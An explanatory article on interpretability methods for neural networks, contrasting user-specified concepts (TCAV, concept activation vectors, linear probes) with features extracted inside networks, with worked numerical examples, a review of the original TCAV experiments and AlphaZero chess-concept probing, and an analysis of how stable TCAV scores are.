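# Explaining neural networks with user-specified concepts, and how this differs from extracting features inside the network

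## What is a concept, what is a feature, and where do they differ?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, using millions or billions of numbers that are set by a training procedure rather than chosen by a person. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers do. Two families of interpretability methods describe the inside of a network in terms people can understand. Concept-based methods start with a property that a person has in mind, such as "striped", and look for it in the network. Feature-extraction methods break the network's internal activity into parts, and people then have to work out what each part stands for.

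Research on both concepts and features began well before the current generation of AI. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this history back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers tested language networks for individual linguistic properties, such as sentence length or syntactic category. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features without labels from networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

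### Activations, directions and scores

A network that sorts photographs of animals, with "zebra" among its classes, receives each photograph as a long list of pixel values. Each of the network's layers computes a new list of numbers from the previous one by multiplying by learned weights, adding the results and applying a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each number in the new list is the output of one neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activations for that photograph. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the last layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons, so it turns every photograph into 2,048 numbers.

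We can treat such a list as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Photographs that produce similar responses in the layer land close together. A direction in this space specifies how much each neuron changes. A direction along one axis changes a single neuron, but most directions change many. The dot product v·z measures how far a point z lies along a direction v, and is computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

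The network's final step gives each class a score, called a logit. The logit for class k is w_k·z + b_k, where z holds the last layer's activations, w_k holds the weights learned for that class, and b_k is a constant. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit.

A linear classifier does the same arithmetic to answer a yes-or-no question. It has weights w and a constant β, and it answers yes when w·z + β is above zero. The boundary between yes and no is flat, and w is the arrow perpendicular to it, pointing to the yes side. Anyone can train such a classifier on a finished network's activations for photographs with and without stripes, adjusting w and β until the answers match the labels as well as they can. The result is a linear probe, and its arrow w is a candidate for the network's "striped" direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues,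 2017) named this arrow the concept activation vector, or CAV.

The last tool is the gradient. For a given photograph, the gradient of the zebra logit lists, for each neuron, how fast the logit changes as that neuron's value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The dot product of the gradient with a direction gives how fast the logit changes for a small step in that direction.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a photograph produces the activations (3, 1). Suppose also that the striped direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra logit is (2, −1). The photograph's position along the striped direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which measures how strongly stripes register in the layer. The zebra logit's rate of change along that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The first number can be large even when the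 second is zero, because, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out, a network can extract a representation of some characteristic of its input that never influences the output.

### Why maps of important pixels were not enough

Before concepts became popular, the usual explanation of an image classifier was a saliency map. It is computed from the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels instead of the neurons, and a pixel appears brighter the more the logit depends on it. Kim and colleagues object that each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know about zebras in general has to compare many maps and generalise by eye. Users also have no control over what the map picks up. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that a map shows where the decisive pixels are but not what about them was decisive.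 A bright patch on a zebra's flank could reflect stripes, black-and-white contrast or short hair.

Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps show people what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture as a caption, so that a network could classify by the object or by the caption. They estimated which one each network relied on from its accuracy on pictures without captions. Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps and rated how much the object and the caption mattered. The workers identified the right one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

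This small study tested two kinds of saliency map and showed workers only those maps. Its results count against saliency maps but don't show that people would have done better with concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) says that users in the study who saw concept scores almost always answered correctly, but the 2017 paper describes no such group.

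### A concept is a function on inputs

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) makes the two families comparable by defining a concept as a function c that takes any possible input x and returns a number between 0 and 1. For "striped", c(x) is 1 for a photograph of a zebra, 0 for a photograph of a plain wall, and in between for a shirt with a faint pinstripe.

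Nobody can write this function out for photographs, but a user can give its value at some points by collecting pictures that have the property and pictures that lack it. This collection is the probe dataset. It can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search engine for some concepts. But the examples are only a stand-in for the concept, and may be a poor one. If every striped picture in the collection shows an animal on grass, the examples fit "grass" as well as "striped".

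The definition covers every function from inputs to [0,1], and almost none of these functions has a name. A concept used to explain a network to people must also be a property that a person can name or show by examples.

In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) quote a stricter definition, which also requires a concept to be important for the model's decisions. That requirement seems a mistake for present purposes. "Striped" would stop being a concept as soon as a classifier ignored stripes, so the question of whether a classifier uses a concept would be settled by definition.

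### Cutting the network in two

To connect a concept with a network, one picks a layer and cuts there. Call the part before the cut h. It takes the input x to the activations h(x). Call the part after the cut g. It takes the activations to the output, so that the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). Kůr and colleagues then define a concept extractor e as a function from activations to numbers between 0 and 1. Run the photograph through h, apply e, and the result is again a function from inputs to [0,1]:

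c(x) = e(h(x)).

They build the extractor in two steps. A map π reads something off the activations, and a function σ turns the reading into a degree of presence. With the linear classifier from above, π(z) = w·z + β, and σ returns 1 if that number is positive and 0 if not. The intermediate reading can be richer than one number. It may be a small map of where in the picture the stripes are, which σ then boils down to a verdict on whether there are any. (Kůr and colleagues call π a "probe" however it came about. In the more usual sense, kept from here on, a probe is a classifier that someone has trained on activations with concept labels.)

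The choice of layer affects which concepts can be found. When Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers at successive layers of an image network, the classifiers recognised simple concepts such as colours well throughout, while accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose towards the later layers. A failure to find "striped" therefore applies only to the layer and kind of extractor used.

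### What people mean by a feature

The word "feature" causes more trouble than "concept", because neighbouring groups of researchers use it for different things. Kim and colleagues use it for the variables that enter the network, such as pixel values, and so do Yeh and colleagues when they speak of "feature-based explanations", which would include saliency maps. In work on network internals it refers to something inside. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a feature as a pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes, and distinguishes the feature's direction φ_i, which stays the same for all inputs, from its strength f_i(x), a number that differs from one input to the next. On the view set out there, a layer's activations are the sum of its features, each direction multiplied by its strength:

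a(x) = f_1(x)φ_1 + f_2(x)φ_2 + … + f_n(x)φ_n.

Others reserve the word "feature" for directions that an algorithm has learned, as opposed to neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the word this way. It compared a random set of learned features with the best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning, which gives some reason for the distinction.

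From here on, a feature is any quantity read from the network's internal activity, whether from one neuron, along one direction, or from one entry in a learned dictionary of directions. Pixels are not features in this sense. Whether a feature means anything to a person, and whether the network's output depends on it, are separate questions that the definition leaves open.

"Concept" is sometimes used loosely too. Kůr and colleagues, like Poeta and colleagues, also apply it to groupings that an algorithm has discovered and nobody has named yet, which are features as defined above.

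### The order of meaning and search

Concepts and features both relate to images as well as to the network. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues describe the representation of a concept as having two parts, one on the human side, usually a set of examples, and one in the network, usually the parameters of the function that ties the examples to the activations. For "striped", the two parts are a folder of photographs and the weights w and constant β at some layer. The concept therefore has a location in activation space, just as a feature does. A feature is also a function of images, since every photograph that goes into the network produces a value for it.

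Even the formulas are nearly the same. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, a linear probe computes w·z + β and checks whether the result is positive. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary while using few entries at a time. Each entry also computes w·z + β, but replaces negative results with zero. The main difference is that the probe learns w from somebody's labels, while the autoencoder learns it without labels, by training to rebuild the activations.

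The equation c(x) = e(h(x)) can be used in either direction. A user who starts from the concept "striped" has c, at least for the labelled examples, and searches for an extractor e that reproduces it. The match will be imperfect, and the user can measure the error on fresh labelled photographs. Someone who starts from the network has e, and the function e(h(x)) follows from it exactly, so there is nothing yet to get wrong. Error becomes possible when a person looks at the photographs that activate the feature strongly and labels it "striped", because the feature may not match the ordinary meaning of the word. Naming a feature is the same kind of claim as saying that a probe detects a concept, and one can check it in the same way.

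*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by authors from many laboratories, also distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineering identifies what role each network component plays, while concept-based interpretability starts with a given role and identifies the components that fill it. The review divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and testing those descriptions. In concept-based interpretability, the user's concept provides the description before any component has been found.

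They argue for starting from the network because networks often solve problems in ways that people would not think to ask about. Some image classifiers recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them in photos. A user who tests such a classifier for "scales" and "fins" could get sensible results for both and never learn about the fingers. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

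The case for starting from the user's concepts is that many people already have a question. An eye doctor examining a classifier for diabetic eye disease wants to know about the lesions that doctors use in diagnosis, and a catalogue of thousands of unnamed directions might not contain them.

Some methods combine user-specified concepts with features found inside the network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes network dissection, which starts with a fixed list of concepts and pictures in which people have outlined each one. For each of the network's existing filters (units that respond to a pattern anywhere in the picture), the method measures how far the region where the filter is active overlaps with the outlined region. These overlaps determine which concept goes with which filter.

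### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Poeta and colleagues classify methods along several dimensions, three of which people often treat as one. The first, just discussed, is who supplies the meaning. Intermediate cases include methods that need only a few labelled examples and methods that have another model generate the labels. The second is whether the network already exists or is still to be trained with the concepts inside it. The third is whether the result describes one input or a whole class.

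Methods differ in how they use concepts and in whether people specify them. TCAV, which Kim and colleagues built on the concept activation vector (CAV), measures the share of a class's images for which moving the network's activations slightly along the CAV raises the class score. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, then makes its decision from those predictions alone. A prototype network compares an image with typical examples it learned during training, which nobody labelled as concepts.

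| Method | Source of the meaning | State of the network | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The user's examples | Already trained | A score for a class |
| Concept bottleneck model | The user's labels | Trained with the concepts inside | Concept values for one input |
| Sparse autoencoder | People, after the search | Already trained | Feature values for one input |
| Prototype network | People, after training | Trained with the prototypes inside | Similarities for one input |

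Results for single inputs can be pooled into a statement about a class, but pooling loses the individual results. If the zebra score rises along the striped direction for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9, but that score doesn't show which photographs are the other ten.

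## How is a trained network tested with a concept that the user supplies?

The best-known procedure is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues presented in 2018. Users don't have to retrain the network, and the concept can be one that had no label in its training data. The user supplies examples of the concept and photographs of the class being studied, and needs access to the network's activations and gradients.

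### From examples to a direction

The user begins with two sets of pictures. For the concept "striped", one set shows striped things and the other is a random sample from a large collection. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, uses 120 pictures in each set.

The user then chooses a layer, runs both sets through h, the part of the network up to that layer, and records the activations. In an image network, a layer often produces a grid with many numbers at each position, which TCAV flattens into one long list. The user then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of lists apart. The classifier's weight vector w, scaled to length 1 and pointing toward the concept side, is the CAV.

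Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations z₁ and z₂. Two striped photographs produce the activations (3, 1) and (2, 3), and two random ones produce (1, 1) and (0, 3). The line 2z₁ + z₂ = 5 separates the pairs with the widest possible gap, because 2z₁ + z₂ equals 7 for both striped photographs and 3 for both random ones. The vector (2, 1) is perpendicular to this line, and dividing it by its length, √5, gives the CAV v = (0.894, 0.447). In this layer, moving towards "striped" means raising the first neuron's activation twice as much as the second's.

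The choice of classifier is open. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) explain in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original code defaults to a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap, as in the example. Logistic regression is a common alternative. Some researchers skip the training and subtract the average random activations from the average concept activations. In the example, the random average is (0.5, 2) and the concept average is (2.5, 2), so this method gives the direction (1, 0) and ignores the second neuron. Four photographs are too few to expect the methods to agree, but in experiments with far more data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that they gave very similar directions.

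Before using a CAV, it makes sense to check that the classifier works on pictures it has not seen. If it cannot tell striped pictures from random ones, there is no reason to think its CAV represents "striped". Kim and colleagues also inspected their CAVs by eye. They sorted pictures of striped things by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, so the "CEO" direction in that layer is probably closely related to suits. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. They also altered a random image until the network's response along a CAV was as strong as possible. They judged that the resulting patterns for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" reflected those concepts. These inspections can expose a badly wrong CAV, but they rely on the judgment of someone who already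 knows what the pattern is supposed to be.

### From a direction to a score

To find out whether the zebra logit depends on this direction, TCAV needs g, the part of the network after the cut. Write g_k for the part that computes the logit of class k. For each zebra photograph x, TCAV takes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations and computes its dot product with the CAV:

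S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v.

Kim and colleagues call this rate of change the conceptual sensitivity. Formally, it compares the zebra logit before and after adding a small multiple ε of the CAV to the photograph's activations, as ε shrinks towards zero:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε.

Nobody repaints the zebra. The photograph stays as it is, and only the activations move.

(The letters in the original paper differ. Kim and colleagues write f_l for the part of the network up to layer l, which is h here, and h_{l,k} for the part from there to the logit, which is g_k here. Their formula reads S = ∇h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) · v, and the h in it is not the h of this text.)

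The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with S(x) above zero. Here is the calculation for five photographs, with the CAV from the example above.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Dot product with (0.894, 0.447) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.894 | + |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.671 | + |
| C | (−0.2, 1) | 0.268 | + |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.447 | − |
| E | (2, −1) | 1.341 | + |

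Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8.

The gradients differ from photograph to photograph because the non-linear rules in the later layers switch different neurons on and off. Near the end of a network, this variation can disappear. If only the final linear step remains, the logit is w_k·z + b_k, and its gradient is w_k for every photograph. Every S(x) is then the same number, so the score can only be 0 or 1. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) applied TCAV to networks that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and found this problem in the last layers of two of its three types of network, where only an averaging step and a linear step follow. A score of 1 from such a layer reflects a single fact about the network's weights, not separate evidence from each of the 166 melanoma images tested.

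### What 0.8 does and does not mean

A score of 0.8 means that for four photographs in five, a small step towards "striped" in this layer would raise the zebra logit. The score doesn't measure how much of the decision stripes account for or how confident the network is. It also doesn't measure how strong the effect is, since it counts only whether the logit would rise, not by how much.

The score ignores the size of each sensitivity. If the gradient for photograph D changes from (−1, 1) to (−10, 10), the photograph's sensitivity drops to −4.47 and the average over the five photographs becomes negative, but the score is still 0.8. It would also stay at 0.8 if the sensitivities of the other four photographs were a thousand times smaller.

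Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to read, and they say one could use a measure that accounts for size. Captum reports both. Its tutorial runs 50 zebra photographs through GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and computes the "striped" CAV twice, with different random pictures each time. In the middle of the three layers tested, both runs give a sign count of 1.0, but the figure based on sizes is 2.20 in one run and 1.08 in the other, a difference that the count doesn't show. The count is also unstable for photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign. *α-TCAV* (2026) criticises the count as overconfident, partly for this reason.

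Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a score near 1 as a push towards the class, a low score as a push away from it, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. A concept that strongly pushes half of the photographs towards the class and the other half away from it also scores 0.5.

The formula has two further limits. The step starts from a photograph of a real zebra, and most such photographs already show stripes, so S(x) measures the effect of adding slightly more "striped", not of removing the stripes. S(x) also uses only the zebra logit. If a step raises the zebra logit by 0.1 and the tiger logit by 0.3, it counts in favour of "zebra" even though it moves the network's answer closer to "tiger".

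### Is the direction better than chance?

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a CAV, and every CAV produces a score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, using the same concept pictures and a new random set each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5 by an amount unlikely to be due to chance. As a further precaution, they halve the usual significance threshold.

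If both sets are random, either one could equally well be called the "concept". Swapping them reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2 (ignoring sensitivities of exactly zero). The scores therefore average 0.5 over many random pairs, although a single pair can give any score.

In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

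A concept can pass the test even when its effect is inconsistent or its pictures are flawed. Suppose that the 500 scores average 0.52 and typically differ from that average by 0.1. The standard error of the average is 0.1 divided by √500, or about 0.0045, so 0.52 is more than four standard errors above 0.5 and passes easily, even though the concept pushes the network's output in the wrong direction for about half of the photographs. The repetition also varies only the random pictures, so a flaw in the concept pictures, such as grass behind every striped animal, affects all 500 CAVs and the test can't detect it.

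Users often run far fewer than 500 rounds. The example on the code page that Kim and colleagues published uses two, and Captum's tutorial uses four random sets. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* ran each concept 20 times. It compared the scores with those from 20 further runs in which both sets were random, rather than with a fixed 0.5, and corrected for testing seven concepts at once. The random baseline is a sensible change because it accounts for how widely random directions scatter in the layer being tested.

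Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found a more serious problem with the t-test. They ran TCAV on GoogLeNet with concepts and classes that should be unrelated, pairing colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks. With the t-test, every concept came out significant, a false positive rate of 100%. They replaced it with a permutation test, which randomly shuffles the labels of the pictures with and without the concept, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels, and repeats this up to 500 times. The real concept counts as significant only if few of the shuffled directions score as far from neutral as it does. This test reduced the false positive rate to 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks, and to zero once they corrected for testing several concepts.

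Pfau and colleagues attribute the difference to the distribution of chance results. Scores from shuffled labels don't follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes, and the t-test underestimates how widely they spread. But their method also replaces the vanishingly small step along the CAV with a step of fixed length, so the change of test may not explain the whole difference. They also chose the pairings with aprons and sharks because these seemed unrelated, though nobody had shown that GoogLeNet ignores colour when it recognises an apron. Even so, a test that never rejects a concept is of little use, and a user who wants to rule out chance should prefer the comparison with shuffled or random directions.

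### Comparing related concepts

Some concepts are so alike that scoring them separately can't distinguish them. CAVs for "brown hair" and "black hair" will point in similar directions, since both mostly separate pictures of hair from pictures of everything else. Kim and colleagues address this with relative CAVs. The user trains the classifier on brown hair against black hair instead of against random pictures, so the resulting CAV points from black towards brown and excludes whatever the two sets have in common. With more than two concepts, the user trains a classifier for each one against the others pooled together, for example striped against dotted and meshed.

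Suppose the ordinary CAVs in a two-neuron layer are (0.8, 0.6) for brown hair and (0.6, 0.8) for black, and the relative CAV is (0.707, −0.707). For a photograph with gradient (1, 0.5), the sensitivities are 1.1 for brown and 1.0 for black. Both are positive, so the photograph is counted once for each colour in the ordinary method. The relative sensitivity is 0.35, which favours brown.

For a photograph with gradient (−1, −1.5), the sensitivities are −1.7 for brown and −1.8 for black, so both kinds of hair count against the class. The relative sensitivity is again 0.35 in favour of brown, but only because brown counts against the class less than black does. A relative score ranks concepts against each other and, as Yeh and colleagues point out, is not suited to finding out whether a concept matters to the network's prediction at all. With two concepts, the score for one is 1 minus the score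 for the other, so they can never both be high. Many of the original experiments used relative CAVs, so their results need to be read with these limits in mind.

### The founding evidence

Kim and colleagues published the method in 2018, along with experiments on image classifiers of that period. Some of these experiments provide much stronger evidence than others.

Much of the evidence consists of results that look right. In GoogLeNet and a later classifier, Inception V3, the scores were high for "red" with fire engines, "striped" with zebras and "Siberian husky" with dogsleds. Some results were less comfortable, with the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" and pictures of people of a particular race highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender or race. The effect of race grew stronger towards the final layer, while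 textures such as stripes already had an influence in earlier layers. Other researchers had reached the ping-pong result by different means. There was no independent record of what the networks relied on for the other results, so their main support is that they agree with common sense.

The dumbbell test is similar but started from a more specific suspicion. Researchers had earlier generated images that a network responded to strongly as "dumbbell", and the images showed an arm holding the weight. The network seemed to have learned the arm as part of the object, but people had only noticed this by looking at the images. Kim and colleagues measured it by computing scores for the dumbbell class, using just 30 pictures of each of several concepts from a search engine. "Arms" scored as more important than the other concepts.

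Only the experiment with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, described earlier, has something close to a known right answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". With noise of 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right one in three pictures out of ten. The noisier the captions, the less they help a network classify the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to use the object.

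They then built one CAV for the object, from pictures of the class, and one for the caption, from pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. For cabs, the accuracy test indicated that all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the object was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This is good evidence that the score can follow a change in what a network relies on, but it comes from only four networks and two reported classes. The standard of comparison is also approximate, because a network that can get the answer from the object alone may still use the caption when there is one.

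The saliency-map study, in which 50 people did little better than guessing, used two of these networks, one trained with no noise and the other with the maximum. Each participant worked with one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between object and caption or favoured the wrong one. Whenever one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not, so a user with both maps could not have known which to trust.

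Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 for no disease to 4 for the most advanced stage. Doctors choose a grade by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms) or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for a sign unrelated to that grade. For grade 1, however, the score was fairly high for HMA, a category of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. Consistent with this, the network often graded eyes as 2 when they should have been 1. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

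The concept score let her say what was wrong in the terms of her own profession, without knowing anything about activations. It is less clear whether she had found the cause of the mistake. The score shows that HMA raises the logit for grade 1, which alone should make the network more likely to answer 1. Explaining why it answers 2 requires knowing how much HMA raises the logit for grade 2 by comparison, and the score can't show that because it only counts how often the effect on grade 1 is positive or negative. One doctor's opinion of one network illustrates how people might use the method, but it doesn't test whether the method helps them.

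In a last, exploratory experiment, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. They produced a picture of near-random noise and a slightly altered picture of something other than a zebra, both of which the network classified as "zebra" with at least 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these pictures were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual scores might help detect adversarial examples, but say that this may not be enough to build a defence on.

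### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Zebra classifiers learn from pictures that people have labelled, so finding human concepts in them is not very surprising. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in a system trained without human data. The AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses both to choose a move. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

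Concepts are easier to label in chess positions than in photographs because many chess concepts exist as computer code. The function for "has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, while the one for "mobility" measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. McGrath and colleagues took such functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more for patterns such as forks and pins. They could then label as many positions as they liked. For most concepts, they trained each probe on around 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

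They trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this at many stages of AlphaZero's training. A layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe can easily fit accidental patterns. To prevent this, they added a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, so that it relies on a small part of the layer. For concepts with a continuous value, they measured success by r², which is 1 if the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

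The study also included two controls. One trained probes on the raw board position instead of the network's activations, to measure how much of a concept can be predicted without the network. The other trained probes to predict random numbers, to check whether the method would appear to find a concept that doesn't exist.

Many human concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations. Once training had reached 64,000 of its million steps, Stockfish's overall judgement of a position, which combines all of its separate measures, could be predicted with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, about when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was changing fast. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate grew more accurate all the way through the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any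 search begins. Other concepts, such as threats in general, were easiest to predict from early layers and much harder from later ones. The network may use them as intermediate steps and then discard them, or may store them later in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts, many of them to do with pawns, could hardly be predicted from any layer.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probes' predictions of Stockfish's judgement were furthest off. In 12 of these the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such exchanges because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to take them into account.

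TCAV and the study by McGrath and colleagues both begin by training a linear classifier or predictor on activations. TCAV then keeps only the direction and measures how a step along it changes the output. McGrath and colleagues instead measure how accurate the prediction is, which shows whether a layer contains information about a concept, not whether the output is sensitive to it. They describe their results as correlations and make no claim about causes. They also followed the concepts through training, whereas a TCAV score usually describes one finished network.

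They also examined the output without using the activations, by fitting a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of who will win from the values of human concepts. After about 128,000 training steps, a formula given only the difference in the number of each kind of piece had weights close to the piece values that beginners learn. With a broader set of concepts, material (the pieces each side has) became important before king safety and mobility. Kramnik, who had not yet seen these numbers, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He saw a better grasp of material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and a better understanding of king safety between 32,000 and 64,000. His judgement supports the results only loosely, but it is independent of the probes.

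Testing AlphaZero with a list of human concepts can only reveal chess knowledge that people already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted concepts from the network without a list. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, to test whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero.

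## How stable is a concept score?

Two people who test the same network for the same concept can get different TCAV scores, because each trains the CAV against a different random sample of pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and a neutral 0.5 in the next. They studied how much this disagreement shrinks when users add more random pictures.

### The direction settles, but the score may not

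You can measure how much a CAV varies by training it many times with fresh random pictures and adding up the variances of its entries across the runs. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that this total falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures in each run, so using ten times as many pictures cuts it to about a tenth. The gradients don't change between runs, so the variance of the sensitivity S(x) falls at the same rate.

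Their experiments mostly agree with the theorem, but the choice of classifier matters more than the theorem implies. They trained CAVs with N random examples, for N between 10 and 300, and fitted a/N + b to the variance. For three textures in one layer of ResNet-50, the fit for the difference of means was about 7.24/N + 0.01, so nearly all of the variance disappears as N grows. For the support vector machine, it was 3.01/N + 0.49, so going from 10 random examples to 300 removes little more than a third of the variance. The rest probably comes from randomness in training the classifier.

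The proof also assumes that the concept pictures are fixed. *α-TCAV* gives the variance for the difference of means when both sets are random. One term in that variance shrinks with the number of random pictures, and another shrinks with the number of concept pictures. If a user has 30 striped pictures, adding more random pictures won't reduce the second term.

The TCAV score behaves differently because it counts the signs of the sensitivities. The CAV in the earlier two-neuron example was (0.894, 0.447), and its dot product with a photograph's gradient of (1, −2) is zero. Rotating the CAV by a quarter of a degree changes the sensitivity to +0.01 in one direction and −0.01 in the other. The two rotated CAVs are practically identical, but the photograph counts fully in favour of the concept with the first and not at all with the second.

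Photographs of the same class often have similar gradients, so their sensitivities can change sign together. If six of ten zebra photographs have sensitivities near 0.9 and the other four have the gradient (1, −2), the first CAV gives a TCAV score of 1.0 and the second gives 0.6.

Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points, and use them to explain why the variance of the score often stopped falling in their experiments while the variance of the CAV continued to fall. The score's variance has to persist only if the true sensitivity is exactly zero, but when the sensitivity is close to zero, it can take an enormous number of examples to get the sign right reliably. If the true value is 0.01 and the noise from a CAV trained on 100 examples has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sign is wrong 46% of the time. With 10,000 examples, it is still wrong 16% of the time.

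How much this matters varies widely. For the texture scores in the ResNet-50 layer, using CAVs from logistic regression, the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted level off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, a variation few users would notice. The figure is 0.15 in one layer of a language network that classifies film reviews. It is 0.31 for the concept "male" in a small network that predicts income, using the support vector machine, so a single score there is close to worthless.

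### Replacing the count with a smooth function

*α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. A larger α makes the function rise more steeply. As α approaches zero, every photograph's contribution approaches 0.5, and as α grows without limit, the method approaches ordinary TCAV.

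With α = 10, a sensitivity of +0.01 contributes 0.54 and a sensitivity of −0.01 contributes 0.46. The six photographs with sensitivities near 0.9 still contribute almost exactly 1 each. The score for the ten zebras is now 0.82 with one CAV and 0.78 with the other, instead of 1.0 and 0.6.

*α-TCAV* sets α to 1/τ for each photograph, where τ is the standard deviation of that photograph's sensitivity across repeated draws of the examples. Φ(S/τ) is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming bell-shaped noise and no prior opinion about the answer. A sensitivity of 0.01 contributes 0.84 if τ is 0.01, but only 0.54 if τ is 0.1.

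This setting doesn't stabilise the result for a truly neutral photograph. If the true sensitivity is zero, S/τ follows the standard normal distribution, so Φ(S/τ) is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is a third of what the yes-or-no count gives, but more examples don't reduce it further, because τ shrinks along with S. With a fixed α, the variance would fall towards zero as examples were added, but the score would depend on a number the user picked.

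### One CAV or many?

If a user can use 2,000 random pictures, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. They recommend using all the pictures to train one CAV only when the user needs the direction itself, for example to steer the network.

*α-TCAV* advises using all the examples to train one CAV in both cases. Splitting the examples makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. If a photograph's true sensitivity is positive and twice the noise in a CAV trained on all the examples, that CAV gets the sign right 98% of the time. With the examples split five ways, each CAV gets it right only 81% of the time, and the average score over the five runs is around 0.81.

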